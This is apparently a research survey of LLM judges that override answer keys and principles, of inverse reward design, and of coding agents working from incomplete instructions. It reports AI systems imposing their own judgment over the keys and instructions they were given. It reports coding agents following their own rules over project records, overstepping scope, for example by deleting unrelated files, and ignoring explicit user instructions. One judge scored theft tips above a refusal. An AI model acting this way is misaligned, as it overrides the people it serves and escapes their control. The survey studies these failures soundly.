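To test the cause most directly, the researchers took questions that a judge had answered differently from the original key and replaced the key with the judge's answer. The gap between the two keys almost disappeared. They conclude that the judges can follow the marking procedure and fail only when the key contradicts what they have learned.

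However, a judge probably has to disagree confidently before it overrides a key. On these questions the original key contradicted the judge's answer, so if any disagreement were enough to make a judge ignore its key, it should have done clearly worse with the original. It did about equally well with both keys, likely because it was unsure of its own answer or because the two answers were close. In one example, the key was "separationism" and GPT-4o's answer was "secularism".

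Making the model larger did not help by itself. On NQ-Open, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5 lost 23.7 points to random swaps, the 32-billion version lost 30.4, and the 72-billion version lost 24.2. Of the two Qwen-3 models that reason before they answer, however, the larger lost fewer points on all four question sets. On SciQ, it lost 13.8 points, while the smaller lost 40.0.

### Telling the judge to trust the key

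Lee and colleagues tried to stop GPT-4o from ignoring its key by telling it not to. Its accuracy on SciQ had been 48.7 points lower with the randomly swapped keys. A new prompt warned that the key might differ from the model's own knowledge and told it to mark by the key alone, which reduced the gap to 34.1 points. A person given such an explicit warning would normally stop assuming that the key matched what they knew, but GPT-4o did so only some of the time.

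However, the warning was only that keys *might* differ from GPT-4o's knowledge. A user with an odd goal would more naturally write that this particular key is deliberately different, but nobody tested that wording. Adding examples of correct marking with swapped keys made no difference on SciQ, where the gap was 49.2 points.

Asking GPT-4o to reason before giving its verdict widened the gap to 66.2 points. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so its accuracy with the swapped key was at most 33.8%. At that level, GPT-4o must have accepted the true answer more often than the key's answer, whereas with the standard prompt it had rejected both.

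GPT-4o's written reasoning shows how this happened. One question asks for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and the swapped key gives Bing Russell instead of Shere Khan. GPT-4o noted that the key was incorrect and that the answer repeated its error, said the right answer was Shere Khan, and marked the answer wrong. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into an incorrect one, and in all of them GPT-4o had appealed to its own knowledge.

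Reasoning did help with plausible swaps, cutting the gap on SciQ from 22.0 points to 17.8. Training a model to reason had mixed effects. With randomly swapped keys on SciQ, the reasoning version of the larger Qwen-3 model scored 85.2% and the ordinary version 49.3%, but the smaller model's score rose only from 54.7% to 58.3%. The experiment doesn't show why the larger model gained so much when prompting GPT-4o to reason did harm.

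### Correcting a mistake or disobeying an instruction

The best case for overriding an answer key is when it contains an accidental error, such as a teacher typing 126 when the correct answer is 10. Llama-3.3-70B would help to some extent, since it accepted the true answer in 58% of such cases on SciQ. GPT-4o would give the teacher almost no benefit, because it would fail most of the students who wrote 10 as well as most of those who wrote 126.

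A key that looks wrong to the judge may be deliberate. Lee and colleagues point out that facts change, that correct answers vary between regions, and that some datasets include counterfactual answers on purpose. Their prompt defined correctness by the key, and they argue that a judge should follow it even when it contradicts what the judge has learned elsewhere. A confident judge can also be wrong. GPT-4o's own answer differed from the unmodified key on 200 of the 452 FreshQA questions. The key may have been wrong on some of these, but a judge that always preferred its own answer would override many correct answers in the key.

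The second reading is right for scoring this experiment, because the researchers meant every key they supplied. But that doesn't show that judges should always follow the key. The prompts didn't distinguish deliberate keys from mistaken ones, so a judge that was good at spotting real mistakes would have scored badly.

Whoever wrote the key would want to know that the judge disagreed with it, but none of the three letters the judge could give meant "I think this key is wrong". GPT-4o said so when the researchers asked for its reasoning, though a training program that uses only the final letter would discard that warning.

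### Criteria and rating scales

Results about answer keys may not carry over to most stated goals, because someone who wants a stubborn negotiator isn't making a claim that a model could know to be false. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) comes closer to the case of an unusual goal. It reversed the marking criteria for 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a collection of health questions with written criteria, and kept the answers fixed. A judge that used the criteria should have changed its verdict each time, but the verdict changed in 16.8% of the pairs involving the model Gemma and 32.2% of those involving LLaMA.

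Those figures probably overstate the problem. Mistral-7B, a small model, wrote the reversed criteria, though the researchers checked some by hand. An answer can also fail both a criterion and its reverse. If one criterion requires advice to see a doctor at once and the other requires advice to wait, an answer that gives neither fails both, and the judge is right to keep the same verdict. Still, such cases would have to be very common to explain why most verdicts stayed the same.

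A judge can also have a default about what numbers mean. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors* (2026) reversed the numbering of rating scales but kept the description of each level, so a high number could now mean a poor answer. The researchers then converted the scores back and compared them with the originals. Across 35 combinations of judge and test, reversing the scale never improved agreement and often reduced it, including for commercial models. GPT-4o-mini had the largest loss on three of the tests. A judge can therefore make mistakes even when a user's request is ordinary, such as wanting 1 to mean "best".

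### Training a judge to follow any principle

A judge trained to follow written principles should rely less on its defaults. Yu and colleagues designed RewardAnything to be such a judge. They wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, used 150 for training, and kept the other 50 for their test, RABench.

The training data contained about 4,000 examples, each with a principle, a user's request and several answers. Four large models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored and ranked the answers by how well they followed the principle, and a program combined their rankings. A small model, Qwen3-8B, then learned to do the same through reinforcement learning. It read the principle and the answers, wrote out its reasoning, scored each answer from 1 to 5, and ranked them all. Its reward depended mostly on how closely it matched the four larger models, with a bigger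 penalty for confusing a very good answer with a bad one than for swapping two similar ones.

The researchers built RABench in much the same way, but two people also checked every ranking, and the team kept only those that both accepted. This left 1,002 rankings, which contain 31,806 pairs of answers. RewardAnything put 81.9% of the pairs in the right order, compared with 71.3% for the same small model before training and 82.5% for the much larger GPT-4.1. When the team removed the principles from both training and use, the score dropped to 67.4%. When they trained the model to copy the rankings directly, without reinforcement learning, it scored 62.3%, lower than before training.

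The comparison with GPT-4.1 is partly circular because GPT-4.1 helped write the answer key. RewardAnything also learned from the same four models that marked it. FsfairX, an old-fashioned reward model with fixed preferences, scored 71.4% on RABench, where random guessing would score 50%. So a judge can score well above chance by favouring answers that are good in the ordinary sense.

*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides an outside test, PrincipleBench, built from human judgements of whether answers were clear, accurate, free of repetition and so on. RewardAnything scored 73.5% on it, while a conventional reward model that is given no principle scored 89.5%. The scoring was harder on RewardAnything, which had to pick the better answer in both orders of presentation, whereas the conventional model scores each answer separately. But a model can score 89.5% without the principle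 only if the principles mostly match what people want anyway.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues also found that judges that reason first did worse on PrincipleBench than those that score an answer in one step. They suspect that training on mathematics and code makes these judges give too much weight to correctness, even when the principle concerns something else. If so, reasoning could help a judge compare an answer with a key but hurt when the goal is unrelated to correctness.

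### An odd principle, and a joke about theft

Yu and colleagues wrote some principles that few people would want. One was to prefer long answers and ignore accuracy completely. They applied it to a test in which the correct answers are short and the wrong ones are long and nicely formatted. Following that principle means preferring the wrong answers, which counts as failure on the test. Principles that put accuracy first scored 82.5% and 81.6%, and the team advises users to state their priorities clearly. They treated the strange principle as an example of bad instructions, so the experiment doesn't test obedience to a goal that somebody really holds.

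Under the judge's instructions, the principle takes priority over "typical general preferences", but the judge should still not endorse harmful content. These two rules fit together awkwardly in one published example, where the principle calls for gently teasing the user and the user asks for the perfect strategy for stealing a PlayStation. One answer refuses in a serious tone, while another jokes a little and then lists tools for the theft.

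RewardAnything gave the serious refusal a score of 1, because it contained no teasing, and the burglary tips a score of 2. But it ranked the refusal above the tips. In its reasoning, it interpreted the principle as calling for humour "without promoting actual theft", although the principle doesn't mention theft or any other harm. Most people would agree with this charitable interpretation here, but it affected only the ranking. An agent trained on the scores would get a higher reward for the burglary tips, while one trained on the ranking would get a higher reward for the refusal.

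### When the user changes the request

A judge can also keep marking against a request that the user has since changed. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, asked judges to pick the better of two records of agents doing the same task. The records include the user's messages and the agent's calls to outside tools. Some of the worse records contain a stale plan. Suppose a user asks for a hotel under $200 a night and later lowers the limit to $120. An agent with a stale plan still books a $180 room.

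Weaker judges often preferred the agent that had completed the original plan. The researchers think these judges reward finished tool calls even when the calls no longer serve the user's purpose. Judges showed a similar fault on tasks that needed no tools, often favouring agents that used them anyway.

Here the judge treats the user's earlier words as the default and discards the later ones, whereas in the answer-key problem it imposes a general idea of what people want. When a user lowers a price limit halfway through, that is also unusually good evidence that they mean it, since people seldom revise a request by accident. Ignoring the new limit is therefore hard to defend as caution.

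The finding comes from reading the judges' mistakes, and Wang, Hu and colleagues don't report how often this one occurred. They give scores for the hardest multi-turn planning tasks, but those tasks also contain other faults, such as invented results. The best judge, Qwen-Plus, chose correctly 68.8% of the time. GPT-5, which had followed its answer keys well, scored 45.8%, slightly below chance. With only 73 pairs, the difference from chance could easily be luck, but GPT-5 was clearly far from reliable. Comparing an answer with a one-word key is much easier than working out which of a user's requests still applies after twenty turns.

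### Principles that nobody meant

None of these experiments shows whether a judge that follows any principle will also follow a mistaken one. A small change to RABench would allow the comparison that the bargaining study lacked, between a user who means an odd goal and one who wrote it by mistake. One of its principles favours concise language without jargon. Somebody could replace "without" with "with", add a note from the user complaining that the last batch of answers was unreadable, and see which answers the judge prefers. In a second version, the user would explain that they are collecting examples of bad writing for a class. A good judge would rank the answers without jargon higher in the first version and the answers with jargon higher in the second.

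RewardAnything's training gives some reason to expect it to do badly on the first version. All 150 of its training principles were intentional, and its reward rose whenever it followed them more closely, so training never rewarded it for questioning one. Models that write answers instead of judging them also have trouble with strange instructions. The best English score on *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a test made up of such instructions, was 75.7%, but the goal in that test is also to comply.

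GPT-5's results support the same conclusion. On SciQ, it accepted 98.8% of the answers that matched a randomly swapped key, including keys that no science teacher could have meant. This was nearly perfect marking for that experiment, but if the same keys had come from a spreadsheet with misaligned rows, GPT-5 would have been wrong to comply on almost every question. Lee and colleagues suggest training judges on conflicts in which the right verdict always follows the key. That should reduce wrong overrides, but it would also teach judges to follow the misaligned spreadsheet, unless some of the examples contain real mistakes and give the judge a way to report them.

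## Inverse reward design: a written reward treated as evidence

If a judge could tell which parts of a goal its author had thought through, it could follow those parts and be more careful with the rest. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way for a robot to estimate this. The robot treats the written reward as evidence of what its designer wants, rather than as the definition of it, and interprets that evidence in light of the situations she had in mind. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to coding agents.

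In their example, an engineer, Alice, builds a robot, Rob, to drive to a target. She expects lawns and dirt paths, so she writes a reward for reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass. Rob then meets lava, which the reward doesn't cover because it never occurred to Alice. A robot that takes her reward literally may drive into it. In the terms used so far, this is an omission. Such gaps are more dangerous when agents are more capable. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed, misspecified objective leads to catastrophe.

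Alice tested Rob on maps without lava. On those maps, a reward with a huge penalty for lava would have produced the same routes as the reward she wrote, so Rob can't infer anything about lava from her choice between the two. Rob can still learn about grass from her choice, because a different number for grass would have changed the routes and she would have noticed.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn this into the single assumption that a designer is likely to write a given reward to the extent that it produces behaviour she truly wants in the training setting. They compare this to Grice's account of conversation, because an agent interpreting a reward, like a listener, considers what else could have been chosen.

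### The formula

The assumption becomes a probability:

P(written reward | true reward) = exp(β × V) ÷ Z

The true reward is what Alice wants. V is the average amount of true reward Rob would collect by following the written reward in the training setting. The parameter β measures trust in Alice as the designer. If β is zero, she picks the written reward at random, and if β is very large, she almost always picks one that works as well as possible in training.

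The normalising constant Z is the sum of exp(β × V) over every reward Alice could have written. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 and compares the behaviour she got with the behaviour she could have got. A route across grass is therefore evidence that she likes grass only if some other reward would have kept Rob off it.

Rob then applies Bayes' rule, weighting this probability by the prior, which is how common that true reward is among designers in general.

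Z takes a lot of computation, because Rob has to plan a route for every reward that Alice might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One sums over a random sample of possible rewards. The other sums over possible routes instead. In effect, this second method has Rob work out the route that the written reward produces in training, pretend to have watched an expert drive it β times, where β represents his trust in the designer, and infer what the expert wanted.

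### A designer who seems to like grass

The following example is much simpler than the experiments. Suppose Alice writes a reward of +1 for every grass cell that Rob crosses. Most people want robots kept off their lawns, so Alice could have reversed the sign by mistake.

In a simple case, the true reward is either +1 or −1 per grass cell, and Alice can write either value. On the training map, writing +1 produces a route with four grass cells, and writing −1 produces a route with none. If Alice likes grass, V is 4 for writing +1 and 0 for writing −1. If she dislikes grass, V is −4 for writing +1 and 0 for writing −1. After dividing by Z, the probability that she would write +1 is exp(4β) ÷ (exp(4β) + 1) if she likes grass and 1 ÷ (exp(4β) + 1) if she doesn't. If she wrote +1, the evidence therefore favours her liking grass by exp(4β) to 1.

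Suppose also that only 1% of designers want their robot on the grass.

| Trust in the designer (β) | Chance that someone who dislikes grass writes +1 | Evidence for a real liking | Probability that Alice means it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 7 to 1 | 7% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 55 to 1 | 36% |
| 2 | 0.03% | 2,981 to 1 | 97% |

Alice has written the same odd reward in every row. If wrongly overriding her and wrongly obeying her are equally bad, Rob should override her at β = 0.5 and obey her at β = 2, so the decision depends on how competent Rob thinks she is.

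The example also shows why Rob needs Z. Suppose every route to the target on the training map crosses exactly four grass cells. Both written rewards then produce equally grassy routes, so Alice had no reason to prefer either, and the probability that she likes grass should stay at 1%, as it does with Z in the formula. Without Z, Rob would compare exp(4β) with exp(−4β) and treat the unavoidable grass as strong evidence that Alice likes it.

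The formula makes mistakes with large consequences rare, which is not always realistic. With twenty grass cells on the route instead of four, the chance that a grass-hater writes +1 at β = 0.5 falls from 12% to about 1 in 22,000. This makes sense for a designer who watches the robot in training and corrects the reward until it behaves as she wants, because she would almost certainly notice it crossing twenty cells of grass. It makes much less sense for a user who types a goal once and leaves, as in the bargaining experiments, because a stray minus sign is just as easy to type when the consequences are large. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of designers' errors is simple and leaves out systematic mistakes.

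### Why trust does not help with lava

Now suppose that 99% of designers want to avoid lava, and that Alice's training map has no lava. Rob would have taken the same route whatever number she wrote for lava, so he learns nothing about lava from her reward, even if he trusts her completely. The evidence is 1 to 1 at every value of β, and the probability that she wants to avoid lava stays at 99%.

A written reward is therefore strong evidence of what its author wants in the situations the author considered, and very weak evidence elsewhere. Suppose a user has a $10 game in mind and tells a player to refuse any offer below 60%. A judge should take the rule seriously for $10 games, even though it is unusual, but the rule is much weaker evidence of what the user wants when the offer is 45% of a million dollars.

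The same reasoning can wrongly override a user with a strange goal. Suppose Alice studies volcanoes and writes +5 for each lava cell, but her training map is a lawn. Under the 2017 assumption, rewards that produce the same behaviour in training are equally well supported, whichever of them she wrote. Her +5 therefore provides no evidence that she wants lava, and Rob falls back on the prior and avoids it. Yet hardly anyone would write +5 next to the word "lava" without having thought about lava. She could fix this by adding lava to the training map, where a route through it would count as evidence, just as the grass did.

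A judge that reads ordinary language can use such evidence. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) extended inverse reward design to language. They point out that a speaker can mention a hazard that isn't present, such as a poisonous mushroom. When a goal is stated in words, the situations its author considered include those she mentions as well as those she tested.

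### Planning for the worst case

Rob can know that Alice's view of lava is uncertain and still drive through it. If Rob maximises the expected reward, it behaves as though the average of the possible rewards were the true reward. When large bonuses and large penalties for lava seem equally likely, that average is zero, so Rob doesn't avoid the lava.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small example in which a program had the reward for every tile in a grid except one, plus a single demonstration of an expert crossing the grid. When the program planned with the average of its estimates, going through the unknown tile had a value of 8.0 and going around had a value of 5.2, so it went through. When it subtracted two standard deviations from each estimate as a penalty for uncertainty, the value of going through fell to 2.7, and it went around. The program had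 inferred the same thing about the tile in both cases, so the caution came entirely from the planning rule.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a worst-case rule. Rob samples a set of rewards that Alice might plausibly have meant, scores each route by the least favourable of them, and takes the route with the best score. The researchers compared picking the least favourable reward once for a whole route with picking it separately at every step. Picking at every step was more robust because Rob then needs only one sampled reward that penalises lava. If Rob picks once per route, a single sampled reward has to contain the worst case for every type of terrain.

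Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, since a reward is only good or bad compared with something. If Rob counts staying at the start as zero, it will tend to stay put whenever it is very unsure. If it counts the average terrain from training as zero, it will tend to look for routes like those it took in training. The second choice worked best in the researchers' tests. The reference point is in effect Rob's default, because it determines what Rob does when Alice's reward gives no guidance, even though she never wrote it down.

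### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on grid maps that they called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They measured how often a robot entered at least one lava cell, and compared robots using inverse reward design with one that took the written reward literally. There were four conditions:

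- **Forgotten terrain.** The robot could recognise lava, but the training map had none, so the number for lava in the written reward had never been tested.
- **Disagreeing sensors.** Two sensors gave the same readings in training. In the test, lava looked like grass to one of them and like the target to the other.
- **Raw measurements.** The robot had no label for any terrain, only 50 numbers describing each cell. The researchers fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target.
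- **Classified terrain.** A program first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the reward depended on the label.

The robots that used inverse reward design reliably avoided trouble in the first two conditions. When the sensors disagreed, for example, they headed for a target that both sensors recognised. They did about as well with raw measurements, although nobody had told them that lava existed. The written reward in that condition was +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass.

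Classified terrain was much harder for every method. The program had no label for lava, so it labeled each lava cell as dirt, grass or target, and it had a fair chance of labeling at least one as a target. A language-model judge has a similar weakness if it reads only a text summary of what the agent did. If the program that writes the summary has no words for an unfamiliar event, the judge can't detect that the event lies outside what the user considered.

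The experiments provide little evidence about people who want something unusual. Lava was bad in every condition, so a robot that avoided everything unfamiliar would always have been right. The measure also counted only lava, so a robot that never moved would have scored perfectly. No real person wrote a reward, and in the first two conditions the researchers drew the written reward at random. In the peer reviews published by NIPS (2017), the conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer asked for a realistic problem with a reward from a human. Another asked where the prior should come from, which matters a great deal for unusual goals. If 10% of designers in the grass example liked grass instead of 1%, the probability at β = 0.5 would be 45% instead of 7%.

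### What caution costs

A robot that avoids whatever its designer didn't foresee will also avoid good surprises, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. The problem is worse for a designer who did want the risky route, because the robot won't do its job.

Liampas (2023), in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, encountered this problem, known as blindness to success. While his simulated robot was still unsure of the reward, some forms of cautious planning kept it near its starting point instead of sending it to its goal. He warns that an extreme penalty for uncertainty could make a robot prefer an action it knows is harmful to a useful one whose reward is uncertain. Much of the loss in performance disappeared once the robot had learned the reward.

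### What the robot has to assume

Rob needs to know which situations Alice considered before it can limit her reward to them. In Lavaland, Rob received the training map. A judge that gets a one-line goal has to guess which situations the writer considered, and the wording can help. Sumers and colleagues asked people to act as guides for mushroom-picking tourists. Some tourists would visit only the patch in front of them, and others would go on to patches that the guide couldn't see. Guides mostly gave instructions ("take the spotted red one") for a single patch and descriptions ("blue ones are bad") when more patches followed.

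The researchers then gave the 2,772 messages from 99 guides to several simulated listeners and measured how well each would choose in future patches. A listener that took the messages literally earned an average of 0.79, and two that assumed a fixed number of patches earned 0.83 and 0.91. A listener that inferred from each message how far ahead the guide was thinking earned 0.94, slightly more than the 0.93 earned by one that knew the true number. A judge could likewise treat "refuse this offer" as a narrower goal than "low offers are insulting".

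Rob must also have the right list of possible rewards. If the prior gives no weight to people who like grass, no amount of evidence will convince Rob that Alice is one of them. We can't expect the method to work when nothing on the list comes close to the truth. The 2017 experiments considered only rewards that add up a fixed number for each feature of the terrain.

A subtler mistake is to be wrong about which options Alice had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she never noticed the cheap one. A robot that thinks she compared them will conclude that she likes paying more. Something similar could happen to Alice if her software accepts only positive numbers. She hates grass and enters +1 because it is the lowest number allowed, but a robot that thinks she could have entered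 −1 will conclude that she likes grass.

Freedman and colleagues simulated such mistakes with people who demonstrated routes across lava maps. The mistakes were usually harmless. In the worst type, the robot's list of the person's options included the best route, which she didn't have, and left out some routes she did have. She chose the least bad route available to her, but it could be the worst one on the robot's list, and the robot then inferred that she wanted as much lava as possible. The average loss for this type was 2.059, compared with 0.228 and −0.001 for two similar types. The study tested routes rather than written rewards, but the inference has the same form.

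### Letting the designer choose between rewards

Alice's finished reward shows only which behaviour she liked best in training. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), Mindermann, Shah and colleagues get more information from her by repeatedly asking her to pick the best of a few candidate rewards.

In their example, Alice designs a program to book flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She first penalises only the price, sees the program choose a $6 flight with a stopover, and adds a penalty for stopovers. The program now picks the $7 nonstop flight that she wants, so she thinks she is done. But she has forgotten to penalise overnight flights, and the next time the program buys a cheap one. Ordinary inverse reward design can't determine whether she minds flying overnight, because her reward shows only that the $7 flight was best.

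The new method therefore offers her two rewards that both leave out stopovers. Optimizing the first would select a $6 overnight flight, and optimizing the second would select an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither flight but prefers the $8 one, so the program infers that she would pay at least $2 more to fly by day. Comparisons between inferior options can provide a lot of information, since a full ranking of four candidate rewards distinguishes 24 possibilities, while learning only which is best distinguishes four.

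The program chooses the question whose answer it expects to be most informative, looking for one where it can't predict Alice's answer but she would have little doubt. The update formula is the same as before, except that Z now covers only the rewards on offer. This makes Z easy to compute, and the program can no longer be mistaken about Alice's options, because it chose them itself. Alice can also set the numbers for one or two features while the program holds the others fixed.

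Repeated choices can also establish that an odd goal is deliberate. In the grass example with β = 0.5, Alice's +1 left only a 7% probability that she meant it. Suppose Rob offers her the same two rewards on a new map, again with four grass cells on one route and none on the other. If she chooses +1 again, the probability rises to 36%, and if she does so once more, it reaches 80%. As with retyping a rule, this works only if she isn't repeating the same misunderstanding. Mindermann and colleagues reduce this risk by letting Alice compare the behaviour each reward produces. If she hates grass and sees Rob's route cross the lawn, she will realise that she has the sign backwards.

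They tested the method with simulated people on flight booking and a small navigation task, using up to 20 questions. Choosing from the full list of rewards gave better results at first, but small sets of options did better after as few as five questions, even when the program picked them at random. Picking informative options helped further. In one test the true reward was more complicated than the program allowed for, and the program became confident but performed badly. The simulated people also made errors at exactly the rate the program assumed (β = 0.5). Real designers' error rates aren't known in advance, and the researchers warn that setting β too high can make the program infer too much from each answer.

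Mindermann and colleagues point out that even well-chosen questions can't reveal Alice's view of lava if the training map has none. Liampas addressed this by continuing to ask questions about new maps as the robot met them, with terrain that earlier maps lacked. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each setting and combines these rewards into one estimate of what she wants.

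In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) had the robot look for revealing situations before deployment. Their program takes the designer's current reward, proposes a new situation where it might fail, and lets her revise the reward. Each situation she checks extends the range over which her reward can be trusted. In a simulated driving task, the program proposed a road with only two other cars, which looked easy but made the car crash. Fourteen robotics experts then designed rewards with the program's help, and the resulting cars broke fewer driving rules on average than when the experts worked from random or obviously difficult situations. The program can propose only situations that its simulator can produce, so if the simulator had no lava, Alice's reward would remain untested on lava.

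## Coding agents given incomplete instructions

A coding agent, a language model that reads and changes a software project on its own, is usually in a better position than Rob, who had no way to learn what Alice thought about lava. If the user leaves something out, the agent may find it in the project's code, logs and documents.

Liu and colleagues give the example of a shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks an agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". The shop's request logs show that most of the timed-out payments went through and only the confirmation was lost, so an agent that does exactly what the owner asked will charge customers twice.

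The stated requirements are those written in the instruction, in this case a retry. The true requirements are what the finished work has to satisfy, including that the shop charges each order exactly once. The inferred requirements are the agent's estimate of the true ones, which starts from the instruction and can change as the agent reads the project. The agent should treat the instruction as evidence of the true requirements, as Rob does with a written reward.

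The missing rule about charging once is an omission. The retry itself is closer to an ill-considered goal, because the owner wants it but would change the request after seeing the logs.

Omissions like this seem to be common. In 100 random sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between users and coding agents, Liu and colleagues found that 56% of the opening instructions left out something the task turned out to need. They judged that the agent could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements that users added later. That figure includes requirements that became apparent only from errors during the session, so the agent couldn't have inferred all of them at the start.

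### Sixty-four projects with missing requirements

Liu and colleagues built TiGanEval, a set of 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, to measure how well agents fill such gaps. Each task has five true requirements that a program can check. The owner's opening message covers none of the five in 39% of the tasks, one in 50%, and two in 11%. The agent can work out the others from the project's code and records, or by running experiments.

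In one task, a manager named Marek wants a nightly check for unexpected changes to his company's services. He asks that it ignore the order in which settings arrive, one of the task's five requirements. He doesn't explain how to count services for his weekly compliance figure, but the project's README file does. Recorded runs show that a fault should get a new entry if it clears and later returns.

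A language model plays the owner, who never sees the list of requirements. The agent can submit its work up to four times. If a submission fails, the owner hears about only one practical result, such as a customer charged twice, and writes a new instruction. The agent may also ask questions, but the owner often doesn't know the answer.

Liu and colleagues compared three conditions:

- **Literal.** The agent gets the owner's partial instruction and must treat it as the complete specification. It may not fix anything else, even if that would improve the project.
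- **Partial.** The agent gets the same instruction, but its prompt describes the owner's messages as evidence and warns that the owner may be wrong about causes.
- **Full.** The agent gets the same prompt as in the partial condition, with an instruction that states all five requirements.

The table shows first-submission results for five of the twelve models. The score is the average share of the five requirements met, and success means meeting all of them.

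| Model | Score: literal | Score: partial | Score: full | Success: partial | Success: full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 31.9% | 48.8% | 88.8% | 10.9% | 64.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 34.7% | 68.8% | 92.2% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 47.5% | 69.4% | 94.1% | 28.1% | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 50.3% | 66.3% | 94.4% | 25.0% | 81.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 41.6% | 58.4% | 93.1% | 10.9% | 78.1% |

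The eight frontier models' success rates fell by 53 to 67 points when the partial instruction replaced the full one. The models could do the work when given the full instruction, and the prompt had told them to look beyond the owner's words, so they mostly lacked skill at finding the missing requirements.

Even so, these models scored 16 to 34 points higher when they treated the instruction as evidence than when they followed it literally. The gap narrowed to 7 to 24 points after four submissions, because the literal agents caught up as the owner discovered what was wrong. In the payment example, customers would be charged twice before the owner discovered the problem.

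The size of the gain depends on how Liu and colleagues built the tasks. They checked that a literal solution would fail several requirements, and they gave their literal agent stricter orders than most users would. The comparison shows that inferring what an instruction leaves out helps when the gaps are large, but it doesn't show how much this would help in ordinary work.

Agents found missing requirements more easily when a mistake showed up in a test run. With partial instructions, the frontier models kept 56–81% of their full-instruction score on software tasks but only 30–66% on research tasks. Overlooking a research requirement, such as a control or a budget limit, usually doesn't make any program fail, so the agent has to notice the requirement in the records.

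### Why the agents failed

Liu and colleagues also read 100 failed attempts from the partial condition and gave each one a main cause.

| Main cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The agent used its own rule instead of the one the project documents | 25% |
| A test run showed the violation, but the agent never fixed it | 21% |
| The agent fixed the reported case but not the rule behind it | 11% |
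| The agent carried out the owner's mistaken belief despite contrary records | 10% |
| The agent never ran the test that would have settled the matter | 5% |
| A repair broke something that had worked | 4% |
| The agent broke down, for example by repeating the same action | 24% |

In the largest group of cases, the agent acted like the judges that ignored their answer keys. The project documented a rule, but the agent followed its own instead and kept to it through several submissions. On Marek's task, GPT-5.6-Sol met two of the five requirements on its first attempt and never improved. It checked its work against its own version of the rules, found nothing wrong, and twice resubmitted the project unchanged.

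In the 10%, agents complied when they should not have. In one task, for example, the owner proposes splitting database text at every comma, although some of the quoted values contain commas. Agents overtrusted their own assumptions more often than they overtrusted the owner, but the prompt had warned them only about the owner. Under an ordinary prompt, agents might well comply wrongly more often.

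Liu and colleagues added a separate planning stage, in which three models investigated the project and wrote a plan before changing anything, but none of the models succeeded more often. They often stopped investigating too early and then carried out an incomplete plan.

### A benchmark in which the project is always right

None of the owners in TiGanEval wants anything unusual, and whenever an owner's words conflict with the project, the correct behaviour is the one that fits the project. The model that designed the tasks was told to include only requirements necessary "for any reasonable owner of the project", and human reviewers checked that the evidence supported a single correct behaviour.

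TiGanEval therefore can't measure whether an agent wrongly overrides an unusual instruction. Suppose a payments team runs a copy of its shop with fake money to practise issuing refunds. The team needs duplicate charges to refund, so it asks a coding agent for retry code that charges again even after a payment succeeds. An agent that wrote code to charge only once would defeat the purpose of the exercise, but the same behaviour would earn full marks in TiGanEval.

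This matters more if developers train agents on such tasks, as Liu and colleagues suggest. An agent rewarded only for meeting the project's requirements would never lose reward for overriding an instruction that deliberately departs from them.

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) scores agents by nearly the opposite standard, classifying acting on intentions beyond the stated task as a kind of hallucination. That standard would protect the refund team, but it could also penalize an agent that checked the shop's logs and charged only once.

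*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) gives a more useful test, which is whether an action materially exceeds what a reasonable user would think they had authorised. Checking the logs before charging a customer again is clearly within that limit, but refunding everyone the shop charged twice last month probably isn't, even if the refunds would be welcome.

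Coding agents sometimes overstep when their instructions don't state limits. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave Claude Code harmless tasks and watched for actions such as deleting unrelated files. Claude Code took no such actions when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, but it overstepped in 17.1% of the same scenarios when the prompt left this out.

### Agents that ignore what the user wrote

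Users often complain that agents disregard plain instructions. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model identified 4,367 posts in which an agent had handled a task in a way its user didn't expect, and these described 6,623 separate failures.

In 863 of the failures (13.0%), the agent broke an explicit instruction, such as one to run the tests first. This was the second-largest of 23 categories, after agents that kept running without making progress. In another 498 cases (7.5%), the agent took on work outside its task. The category closest to wrong compliance, in which the agent deferred to the user despite contrary evidence, had only 90 cases (1.4%).

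The Reddit counts don't show that agents override users ten times as often as they wrongly obey them, because people post about what frustrates them, and an agent that agrees with a mistake may not frustrate anyone until later. Mittal and colleagues also showed concrete scenarios to 73 experienced users. Of the 17 who rated undue deference, 15 had experienced it. Across all categories, the Reddit counts were almost uncorrelated with how many participants had experienced each failure.

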